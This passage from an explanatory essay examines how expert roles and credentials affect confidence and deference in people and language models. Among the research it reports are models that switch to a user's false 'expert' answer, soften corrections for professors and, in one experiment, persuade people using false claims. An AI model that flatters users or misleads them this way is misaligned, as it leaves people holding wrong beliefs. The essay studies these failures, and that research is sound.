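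Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and Dunning tested the effect of this feeling in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). They asked people how much they knew about personal finance, then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, some of which were invented, such as "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiar they claimed to be with the invented terms. Differences in real financial knowledge didn't account for this. In another experiment, on other topics, people did the same even after being warned that some terms were invented.

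Those results are correlations, and people who feel like experts may simply be more inclined to claim knowledge. To test for cause and effect, Atir and colleagues gave some participants an easy geography quiz, some a hard one and some no quiz. The easy quiz made people feel more knowledgeable about geography, and they then claimed more familiarity with places the researchers had made up.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning later found, in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), that true experts were less likely to claim knowledge they didn't have, while self-perceived experts were more likely to. True expertise reduced overclaiming most among people who also thought of themselves as experts. A biologist who has never heard of a biology term has good reason to doubt that it exists, but someone who only feels knowledgeable doesn't.

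Feeling like an expert may also make people less willing to consider other views. Victor Ottati and colleagues (2015) called this the "earned dogmatism" effect. They put people in situations designed to make them feel like experts or novices, then measured how open-minded they were about the subject. Those who felt like experts were less open-minded. The researchers argued that society allows experts to be dogmatic, so people who see themselves as experts feel entitled to stop considering other views.

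Robert Calin-Jageman (2018) repeated some of the experiments as closely as possible and found the effect only with some of the methods for making people feel expert. Results that vary this much among people are a risky basis for predicting the effect of a new method, such as a sentence in a prompt. Closed-mindedness also differs from poor calibration, because someone who refuses to reconsider an answer may have been right to be sure of it.

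Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, report that people who had been made to feel ignorant gave more weight to economists' opinions. Together with the geography quiz, this suggests that people can be made to feel more or less knowledgeable without any change in what they know.

### What carries over to a prompt

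The geography quiz is the closest human parallel to giving a model an expert role, because it raised people's sense of expertise without giving them any relevant knowledge. People's claims to know invented cities also resemble the unsupported details that Ji and colleagues found in models' answers. Longer answers can't explain the human result, though, because people were only ticking "familiar" beside a place that doesn't exist.

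Moore and Healy's model suggests one way feeling like an expert could raise confidence. Suppose the feeling makes people expect two more right answers out of ten, without changing the impression they get from the quiz itself. Their estimate of their score after the quiz would then be higher by $2w$. With the weights from the trivia experiment, the increase is about 0.34 on a hard quiz and 0.13 on an easy one. Overestimation on the hard quiz would grow from 0.79 to 1.13, while underestimation on the easy quiz would shrink from 0.22 to 0.09. This would make people worse calibrated on hard questions and better calibrated on easy ones.

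Michael and colleagues found a similar hard-easy pattern in language models without any assigned role. If an expert role raised a model's general expectation of success, we would expect its stated confidence to rise most on questions where it is least able to tell whether it is right. But nobody has shown that a role works this way, and Moore and Healy didn't manipulate how expert their participants felt.

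People who took the quiz had also just answered a set of geography questions correctly, which gave them some evidence of their ability, though the questions were too easy to prove much. A model prompted with "You are a world-class geographer" hasn't answered any questions, so it has no such reason to revise its estimate of its own ability.

Ottati's explanation might apply more easily to language models, since it depends on what people expect of experts. A model could learn from text that experts are allowed to be dogmatic, and answer dogmatically when given the role. It could equally learn that good experts qualify their claims, as the answers on Stack Exchange often did.

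The parallel with real expertise is much weaker. A physicist spends years learning physics and finding out which of her answers were wrong, and both can improve her calibration. Telling a model it is a physicist provides neither the knowledge nor the corrections. Developers can train a model on questions with known answers and reward it for accurate confidence, but that happens before anyone writes the prompt, so the model benefits with or without the role.

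## Why do people and models defer to credentials?

An overconfident answer does harm when someone relies on it, so the damage from an expert role depends on the reader as well as the model. People often defer to advisers who have titles or sound confident, often with good reason, because people with credentials usually know more. Deference goes wrong when the title is a poor guide to the answer and nobody discovers the error, which is often the situation for readers of AI answers. Language models also defer to users who claim to be experts, although the strongest models in a 2025 test rarely did.

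### Doctors' orders

In a study of deference to a title, Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) had a man calling himself Dr. Smith telephone 22 nurses on night duty. He told each one to give a patient 20 mg of "Astroten", an invented drug whose label gave a daily maximum of 10 mg. None of the nurses had met him, and hospital rules didn't allow them to take such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of them set out to give the drug before a hidden observer stopped them, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*.

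Interviews afterward suggest that only some of the 21 were deferring to the doctor's expertise. About half hadn't noticed the overdose, and the others noticed it but assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. The researchers made no comparison calls from someone without a medical title, so the experiment can't show how much the title mattered.

Rank and Jacobson (1977) found far less obedience when they telephoned 18 nurses with a similar order. Their caller used the name of a physician the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only two prepared to give the overdose. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the researchers changed three things at once. The title can't explain it, since a known physician should have at least as much authority as a stranger. More likely, the nurses knew enough about Valium to recognize the error, or a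 colleague did.

Later simulations fall between these extremes. Simply Psychology describes one in which 24 of 48 pediatric resuscitation teams followed a senior physician's incorrect drug order. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021), students assisted an actor playing a senior doctor who kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient, a mannequin, was in danger. Of the 59 students, 38 directly challenged him.

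A title can also make a speaker seem credible when the content is worthless. Donald Naftulin and colleagues (1973) introduced an actor to audiences of psychiatrists, psychologists and other educators as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", with impressive but fictional credentials. He gave a charming lecture full of double talk and contradictions, and most of the audience rated it favorably. But the experiment had no comparison lecture without the credentials or without the charm, so it can't separate the effect of the title from that of the delivery.

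### When deference makes sense

Credentials carry information about people. On GPQA, as mentioned earlier, people with PhDs in the field score about 65% and skilled non-experts about 34%. If their errors are independent, the expert is right and the non-expert wrong on 43% of the questions (0.65 × 0.66), and the reverse happens on 12% (0.34 × 0.35). So when only one of them is right, it is the expert 3.6 times as often as the non-expert.

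In general, if the listener's accuracy is $a$ and the adviser's is $b$, the odds in the adviser's favor are

$$\frac{b\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-b)}$$

These odds are better than even whenever the adviser is more accurate than the listener. A non-expert who always sided with the PhD would do much better than one who never did. Violato and colleagues describe obedience as a mental shortcut that usually serves people well, and cite evidence that deferring to a leader lets medical staff concentrate on one task.

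But a title is only indirect evidence that someone is right about the question at hand. The title may be false, as Dr. Fox's was, or belong to a different field. The listener may also know something specific that outweighs the adviser's greater general knowledge. Hofling's nurses knew less about medicine than a doctor would, but they had a label with the maximum dose printed on it.

A title in a prompt is even weaker evidence. Anyone can type "You are a world-class physicist", and models given expert roles are usually no more accurate than they are without them. A reader who trusts the answer more because of the role is misapplying a rule that works for people.

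### What confidence gains and loses

Psychologists often study advice with a procedure called the judge-advisor system. A person answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then gives a final answer. For numerical questions, researchers can measure how far the person moved toward the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

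Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes such experiments and related research on persuasion. These studies found that people rely more on sources that researchers describe as credible, on advisers who have been accurate before and on advisers whose confidence has matched their accuracy. People can sometimes judge advisers without learning the right answers. In one experiment, participants guessed the years of historical events, and an adviser who dated the US Constitution to 1450 would have looked unreliable to anyone who knew roughly when it was written. In another, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, but such agreement is a good sign of accuracy only if people's own answers are usually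 right.

Confidence makes an adviser more credible until it turns out to be misplaced. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett (2007) describes their first experiment in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In it, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The witness was either certain or unsure, and either did or didn't make an error about when a thief had left a room. The students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one.

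In the second experiment, 103 people compared a confident and an unsure witness who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They favored the confident witness at first, then switched to the unsure one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. The confident witness's error was unrelated to the accident, but it showed that this witness could be sure and wrong.

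The Brier score treats the witnesses in much the same way. If one states 95% confidence and the other 60%, and both are right, their penalties are 0.0025 and 0.16. If both are wrong, the penalties are 0.90 and 0.36, so the confident witness has the worse score. In a later paper, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have better information, such as evidence of the witness's calibration. This protects listeners from an overconfident witness only if they find out about the witness's errors.

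### Assistants that are always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested how much this kind of evidence matters when the adviser is a language model. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first three experiments the assistant was GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned it an answer to defend in each discussion, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false claims. This is a harsher test than a conversation with an ordinary chatbot that happens to be wrong.

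In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been very unsure about, the assistant always disagreed with them. They adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had been right about the first four questions, and 61% of the time if it had been wrong about all four. In the second experiment, participants never learned the right answers. They adopted the assistant's answer 90% and 89% of the time, respectively, even though they rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one.

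People might reasonably follow an adviser when they have almost no idea of the answer, so the third experiment ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The researchers randomly assigned the 420 students to conditions. Half had conversations with the assistant, which always argued for the wrong answer, while the others saw only a line stating which answer was correct. The table shows how often students gave up their right answer.

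| What the student saw | Feedback, assistant right before | Feedback, assistant wrong before | No feedback, assistant right before | No feedback, assistant wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

When the students got feedback, they learned whom to trust, but a good record also made them more likely to be misled by the assistant's next error. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. The students also gave up their right answers far more often after a conversation (42% overall) than after seeing a bare answer (17%). The arguments and the exchange probably explain much of this difference, but the descriptions may have mattered too. The instructions described the bare answer as "a hint from an experimental AI assistant", whereas those in the earlier experiments described the conversation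 partner only as "an advisor".

The experiments offer some evidence that people can detect falsehoods unaided when they know something about the subject. In the first two experiments, before the assistant had any track record, participants who disagreed with it on questions they had felt sure about switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, whether the assistant was right made no difference. People usually consult an expert, human or artificial, about questions they are unsure of.

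In the fourth experiment, participants who got feedback talked to either GPT-5 or another person, and the instructions called both "an advisor". They ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the person 65%. Nearly everyone who talked to the model recognized it as an AI, which may have made them more likely to agree. But its messages were also about four times as long as people's, and it probably had more relevant knowledge.

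### Label, tone and content

An expert role can affect a reader through its label or through the answer it produces. Users who type the role themselves see the label, but it should have little influence on them because they made it up. People using an app may never see a role that the developer put in the system message, unless the company markets the app as, say, an AI doctor. Even if they don't see the role, it may still change the answer's tone, length and claims. Experiments have to vary the label and each of these features separately to show which makes people rely on the answer.

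The closest evidence on labels comes from studies that Jones and colleagues cite, in which people relied more on systems that researchers described as more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of how AI affects people's judgment of their own abilities, cites another study, which suggests that simply knowing advice comes from an AI can lead people to rely on it too much. But in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, about half of those who talked to a human adviser thought it was an AI, and this belief made no significant difference to how often they changed their minds. None of these labels was a claim of expertise, so the effect of calling an AI an expert could be larger or smaller.

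Koch describes a randomized experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and feedback only partly reduced it. An overconfident model could therefore damage its user's calibration as well as its own. Zhou and colleagues found that readers rely on plain answers about as often as on emphatic ones, so an expert role that removes hedges such as "probably" might do as much harm as one that adds words such as "definitely".

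Koch also reviews experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Expert roles tend to make answers longer, so a role might increase reliance even if the reader never saw it and the model's stated confidence stayed the same. None of these studies tested the whole sequence from role to length to reliance. A direct test would show readers answers written with and without the role, first with the label hidden and then with it added.

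The questions an assistant declines to answer also affect how people treat the rest of its advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions with help from an AI. The AI advised some participants on all eight decisions and the others on all but two, chosen at random. The researchers measured how often people accepted its advice on the last two decisions, where everyone got a recommendation. They never told participants who was right.

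In this experiment, "expertise" means how financially skilled participants considered themselves, not a label on the AI. Among those who rated themselves highly, acceptance of the AI's advice was 38.2% when it always advised and 53.3% when it sometimes abstained. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which was not a statistically significant change, but the difference between the two groups' responses to abstention was significant. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that abstaining spares people who feel expert the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgment.

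The self-rated experts may also have been more receptive because of how the AI was described to them. The researchers told participants in the abstention group that the AI would give a recommendation when its input was judged to be beneficial. This implied that any advice the AI gave was worth having, much as a credential would. But the AI stayed silent at random, so its silence was unrelated to the quality of its other advice. The experiment didn't test the description and the silence separately, so it can't show which of them had the effect.

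### When the user claims to be the expert

"You are an experienced physician" and "I am an experienced physician" are different manipulations. The first gives the model a role and may make it too sure of its own answer. The second gives it information about the user and may make it too willing to give up a right answer or leave the user's mistake uncorrected.

In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) tested the second kind on 22 models. They asked each of 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a confident false claim from an expert in the field. A medical question might end with "As an experienced physician, I am confident that option B is correct."

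The paper's main measure, the follow rate, is the share of questions on which the model gave the answer in the false claim. This includes questions where the model had chosen that wrong answer anyway. The last column of the table excludes those questions, based on the paper's counts of how each answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy without the claim | Accuracy with the claim | Follow rate | Switched to the claimed answer |
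|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.0% | 3.5% | 94.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 | 72.1% | 18.4% | 80.3% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80.6% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.1% | 61.1% | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.4% | 83.3% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 92.5% | 3.6% | 0.9% |

When GPT-4 adopted a wrong answer from the user, its token-probability confidence averaged 94.8%, compared with 86.9% when it answered correctly. A false claim from the user therefore damaged its calibration far more than giving the model an expert role has been shown to. GPT-5 switched to the user's answer on only 12 of the 1,302 questions.

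Deferring to an expert is sometimes the right choice. By the odds formula above, a model that is less than 80% accurate should side with a physician who is right 80% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 44%, would gain a lot from deferring to real physicians. It did badly here because Celebi and colleagues tested only false claims, so a model that ignored all experts would have scored perfectly on resistance.

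Accuracy doesn't explain the differences between models, either. GPT-4o mini was less accurate than GPT-4 but switched about a ninth as often. The companies' training methods probably matter more, though this test can't show which ones.

The test also can't isolate the effect of the credential. The added sentence includes a title, a statement of confidence and a suggested answer, and no version had a layperson make the same claim. Some of the models might have followed "I'm fairly sure it's B" just as often without the title.

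Subject matter seems to affect deference, but the paper overstates how much. GPT-4 followed 98% of false claims about "global facts", and the paper misreports this figure as the average across all models. The average must be lower, because the rate was 15% for GPT-4.1 and 9% for GPT-5. Even so, GPT-5 followed more false claims about global facts than about elementary mathematics, where it followed none. A model can check an arithmetic claim by working through the problem, but it can't derive an obscure fact that it doesn't remember.

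### Professors' mistakes and students' mistakes

Experts also make mistakes while asking about something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded to false statements in five languages. In one prompt, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or study resources related to the statement. In another, a professor of the subject asked for related academic papers. A third just asked whether the statement was true.

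The models often failed to mention errors that they could identify when asked directly. They pushed back in some form in 65.3% of their responses to the students and professors. When they did, they were generally less likely to tell professors than students that the statement was wrong, and more likely to use softer wording such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Some responses also praised the false statement.

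The two prompts differ in more than the user's title. A request for academic papers may lead to a discussion of competing views, while a student revising for an exam needs to know which facts are right. A cleaner comparison keeps the user and the request the same and changes only the source the user gave for the statement. The models pushed back less when that source was a textbook than when it was a friend. This suggests that authority does affect their corrections, even when it belongs to the source rather than the user.

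Soft corrections are less likely to work. The researchers showed 300 English, German and Chinese speakers false statements and had them rate each statement's accuracy before and after reading a model's response to the student prompt. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even after explicit refutation, English speakers rated only 46.7% of the false statements as inaccurate, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only indirect pushback that followed some affirmation significantly changed beliefs, so bluntness may not work equally well everywhere. The participants were not professors, who might be better at noticing a tactful correction in their own field.

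None of these experiments combined an expert user with an expert role for the model. Such a role might help a model reject a user's false claim, but it could also make the model reject a correct one. Suppose a model that is right 72% of the time disagrees with a real physician who is right 85% of the time. The odds favor the physician by 2.2 to 1, so the model should defer. If an expert role led the model to act as though it were right 90% of the time, the same calculation would give odds of only 0.63 to 1, and the model would keep its answer even though the physician was still more than twice as likely to be right.

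## How often does statistical prediction beat expert judgement?

A physician can know far more than a patient and still predict less accurately than a simple formula. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of statistical rules, which are fixed formulas that combine recorded facts about a case. In a review of 136 comparisons, the rule was more accurate in nearly half, the two were about equally accurate in about half, and the expert was more accurate in only eight. Experts were better at choosing which facts to consider than at combining them. Telling a model it is an expert may therefore lead it to imitate the weaker part of expertise, because the role invites it to give verdicts as an expert would.

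### The same facts, combined in two ways

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the comparison in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A clinician can think over a patient's test scores, life history and interview ratings, perhaps discuss them with colleagues, and reach a judgment. Alternatively, someone can enter the same data into an equation. Grove and Meehl call these the clinical and mechanical methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

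Dawes, Faust and Meehl explain in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993) that statistical prediction and expert judgement differ in how they combine facts, not in where the facts come from. A formula can include an interviewer's impression if the interviewer records it as a number. But a single fact may predict better than an impression. In their example from parole decisions in Pennsylvania, interviewers' ratings correlated at 0.27 with a later outcome, while past heroin use alone correlated at 0.45.

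Meehl found about 20 studies that compared statistical rules with clinicians' judgement, on outcomes that ranged from academic success to violence. The rules did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. They often did so with only part of the information available to the clinicians, as Kahneman and Klein note in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

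### How large the advantage is

The review of 136 studies is Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), which covers predictions about human health and behavior. The rules were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. If an expert is right 60% of the time, a rule is right 66% or 70% of the time, depending on whether the 10% is relative or in percentage points. Kahneman and Klein give the number of studies with each result.

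| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rule more accurate | 63 | 46% |
| About equal | 65 | 48% |
| Expert more accurate | 8 | 6% |

These shares depend on how large a difference has to be to count. In Grove and colleagues' analyses, rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies.

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners from 56 years of research. In the most rigorous set of comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. The advantage varied with the kind of prediction, the type of formula and the amount of information available. Both reviews cover mental health and probably share many studies, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

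More recent assessments mostly agree. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023) describes the advantage found by Grove and colleagues as small but consistent, and reports that statistical models have since extended their lead in areas such as academic success and cancer survival. In a current textbook on psychological assessment, Petersen concludes that formulas are at least as accurate as clinicians, with very few exceptions.

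A statistical rule can beat expert judgement and still predict poorly. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a formula for graduate admissions whose predictions correlated at 0.4 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee. A dean dismissed the formula, writing that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in ratings and the committee for 4%, and that there was no reason to think anyone could predict the other 84%.

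### A formula that beats the person it copies

A formula can predict better than an expert even when it is fitted only to that expert's judgements. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed this with data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on a personality test profile of 11 scores.

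For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that weighted the 11 scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses to set the weights, so he couldn't have adjusted them to correct the psychologist's mistakes. He then compared the ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses.

The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it copied in 86% of cases. The result was the same when Goldberg built the formulas on half of the patients and tested them on the other half. Even when he built them on only a tenth of the patients, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. But the gains were modest. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists.

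Goldberg used an equation that separates what an expert loses through inconsistency from what the expert gains through insight:

$$r_{\text{expert}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e$$

Here $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and $R_s$ measures how well the psychologist's formula predicts the psychologist's ratings. $G$ is the correlation between those two weighted sums. $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and the ratings that the two sums don't predict, so it captures any valid insight that a weighted sum misses.

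The averages were $G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$. The formula's accuracy is therefore $0.68 \times 0.46$, or 0.31. Departing from their own formulas lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about 0.07, and their extra insight raised it by about 0.05.

The psychologists might have had good reasons for some of those departures, but Goldberg's other results suggest that many were random. People get tired and distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on another day. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists cancels much of this noise and keeps whatever insight they share. The average rating correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical formula, and replacing it with a formula fitted to it lowered the correlation to 0.33. Kahneman and Klein cite a large later review by Karelaia and Hogarth, which also found that copies usually beat the people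 they are based on, and that people's inconsistency is a major reason.

These results qualify Meehl's case, because he mostly compared rules with individual experts, and a group's average is harder to beat. But in Goldberg's data, a rule that added three of the 11 scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the group's average and 0.39 for the best psychologist.

### Why equal weights do so well

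Even rules with crude weights can beat experts. Dawes gives the example of two applicants to graduate school. One has a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, and a college grade average of 3.3 out of 4. The other has 680 and 3.7. Adding each applicant's raw numbers would make no sense, because the difference in test scores would far outweigh the difference in grades.

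The rule first has to put both measures on the same scale, by converting each number into its distance from the average in standard deviations. Suppose applicants average 650 on the test, with a standard deviation of 75, and 3.5 in their grades, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With equal weights, their totals are

$$\frac{750-650}{75} + \frac{3.3-3.5}{0.25} = 1.33 - 0.80 = 0.53$$

$$\frac{680-650}{75} + \frac{3.7-3.5}{0.25} = 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20$$

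so the rule prefers the second applicant. Nobody has studied past students to find out whether grades matter more than test scores. The person who made the rule only had to know that higher is better on both.

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested such rules on five data sets. They also tried random weights, keeping only the direction of each variable's effect, and averaged the results of 10,000 random rules for each data set. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes. The last column is for weights fitted to known outcomes and then tested on new cases.

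| Prediction | Human judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students there | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
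| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the human judges in all five sets. Random weights did about as well as or better than the copies of the judges in four sets, and slightly worse in the laboratory task. This changes the interpretation of Goldberg's result, since the copies apparently succeeded because they were consistent and weighted each factor in the right direction, not because the experts had found especially good weights.

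The explanation is that moderately wrong weights give almost the same ranking as the best ones. Suppose two standardized variables, $X$ and $Y$, are uncorrelated and the best weights are 2 and 1. The correlation between the best rule and the equal-weight rule is

$$\text{corr}(2X+Y,\; X+Y) = \frac{2+1}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.95$$

If the best rule correlates at 0.50 with the outcome, equal weights still reach about 0.47. Weights fitted to a small sample can easily lose more than that difference of about 0.03, because they partly reflect chance. According to Dawes, fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per variable to reliably do better than equal weights on new cases. Fitted weights did clearly better in the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients per variable, while equal weights did slightly better in the Illinois data, which had nine students per variable.

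The table provides only weak evidence about experts. Graduate students predicted the Illinois grades, and the ellipses were a laboratory exercise. The admissions committee members were experts, but Dawes could compare their ratings with later faculty ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. With so few students, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value from about −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also rejected the applicants it rated lowest, which left less variation in its ratings and probably lowered their correlation with success.

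Simple rules have also done well outside universities. In one study, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and were right 74% of the time on average. Predictions based on a firm's ratio of assets to liabilities alone were right 80% of the time, and only nine officers did better.

In Dawes's best-known example, a formula predicts a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. It correctly classified 40 of 42 couples. In a later study of 28 couples, the formula's score correlated at 0.81 with happiness, but those couples rated their happiness after keeping count. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, warns that counting first can cause trouble, since one woman decided to divorce after tallying the results.

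### What the formula needs from experts

People chose the variables for all of these rules. Someone had to know that grades and test scores might predict success, record them, and decide whether a high or low value was a good sign. Dawes argues that experts excel at this. Chess grandmasters consider no more moves than weaker experts do, but they know which ones to look at.

In a study of Hodgkin's disease by Hillel Einhorn (1972), expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But a statistical model based on the features they had recorded did predict survival, so the doctors had noticed the relevant features but combined them badly.

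The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts would sometimes do better to use a formula that a clever eight-year-old could apply, though they add that finding the formula takes some expertise. On this view, the usual comparison between expert and formula is slightly misleading, because the formula contains some of the expert's knowledge and leaves out the expert's fresh judgement of each case.

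### Broken legs

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to following a rule. A rule can't allow for every rare, decisive fact, and people often notice such facts at once. If a formula gave a 90% chance that a professor would go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knew the professor had just broken a leg would ignore it.

But experts may see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a rule gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and two of its errors involve a real broken leg. An expert who overrides the rule only in those two cases gets 72 right. If the expert also overrides 18 other cases for reasons that find errors no better than chance, those changes will correct about five errors and introduce about 13, so the total falls to about 64. With two possible answers, overriding a rule helps only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert changes.

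*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that experts did no better than the formula in practice. Researchers had once hoped that experts would at least match its accuracy and use their extra insight to improve on it. Petersen leaves more room for human review, which could make predictions more accurate but could also add bias.

A formula's mistakes may also look worse than an expert's. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital that stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no one had found a clinician who made fewer errors overall. He suggests that clinicians record their own predictions so that they can count their failures instead of remembering only their successes.

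### Poor data and changing conditions

The quality of a formula's predictions is limited by the quality of its data. If professors' ratings of students are prejudiced, a formula that predicts those ratings accurately will reproduce the prejudice. Consistency makes this worse in one respect, because the formula applies the same bias to every applicant. Kahneman and Klein still credit loan formulas with making lending fairer, because the formulas replaced loan officers' impressions of applicants with recorded facts.

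Klein's side of the debate stresses how much a statistical rule requires. Its makers need a trustworthy list of variables, an outcome they can measure reliably, and many similar cases. The benefits must justify the cost, and conditions must stay stable enough that the rule doesn't go out of date. Someone also has to keep checking its performance, which is difficult because people become less vigilant when they rely on a formula.

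Many decisions still depend on experts because these requirements aren't met, but that doesn't mean the experts are accurate. If nobody can measure the outcome well enough to build a rule, the expert can't easily learn from it either. Dawes argues that equal weights can still help in such cases, since they don't require outcome data, but without that data nobody can check whether they help.

### When intuition deserves trust

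Physicians beat formulas at some tasks. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 studies in which physicians and scoring systems used the first 24 hours after admission to predict which patients would die. It compared them by diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a predicted death among patients who died, divided by the same odds among survivors. The physicians' ratio was 1.92 times as high, with an interval from 1.19 to 3.08. For example, if a scoring system correctly predicts the outcome for 76% of patients who die and 76% of those who survive, physicians with this advantage would do so for 81% of each group.

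This differs somewhat from Meehl's comparison, because physicians at the bedside can see things that a scoring system doesn't record. Some of their predictions may also have come true because they gave less aggressive treatment to patients they expected to die. In the few direct comparisons elsewhere in medicine, diagnostic rules have rarely been clearly better than doctors. Often the two just balance missed diagnoses against false alarms differently.

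Daniel Kahneman spent his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. Although they started from opposing views, they agree on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

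Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Klein's colleagues found that some could recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, though they couldn't at first explain how. Interviews identified the cues they used. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because the market price already reflects any useful public information. Tetlock's political experts also failed it when they made long-range forecasts.

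On this account, rules have the greatest advantage over people where cues are weak, since a formula can detect a faint pattern and apply it every time. Rules can also do better where cues are very strong, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Most of the tasks that Grove and colleagues reviewed were noisy or complex, so their results are weaker evidence about experts who work with clear cues and prompt feedback. Larrick and Feiler report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but develops only under certain conditions.

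Even a real expert can fail outside a narrow range of tasks. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and an analyst who can judge a company's prospects may be unable to tell whether its shares are cheap. Experts' confidence doesn't reliably show where their skill ends. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel sure when the information they have fits together, even if it is weak or repetitive. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would succeed. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about each new candidate.

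### What an expert role borrows

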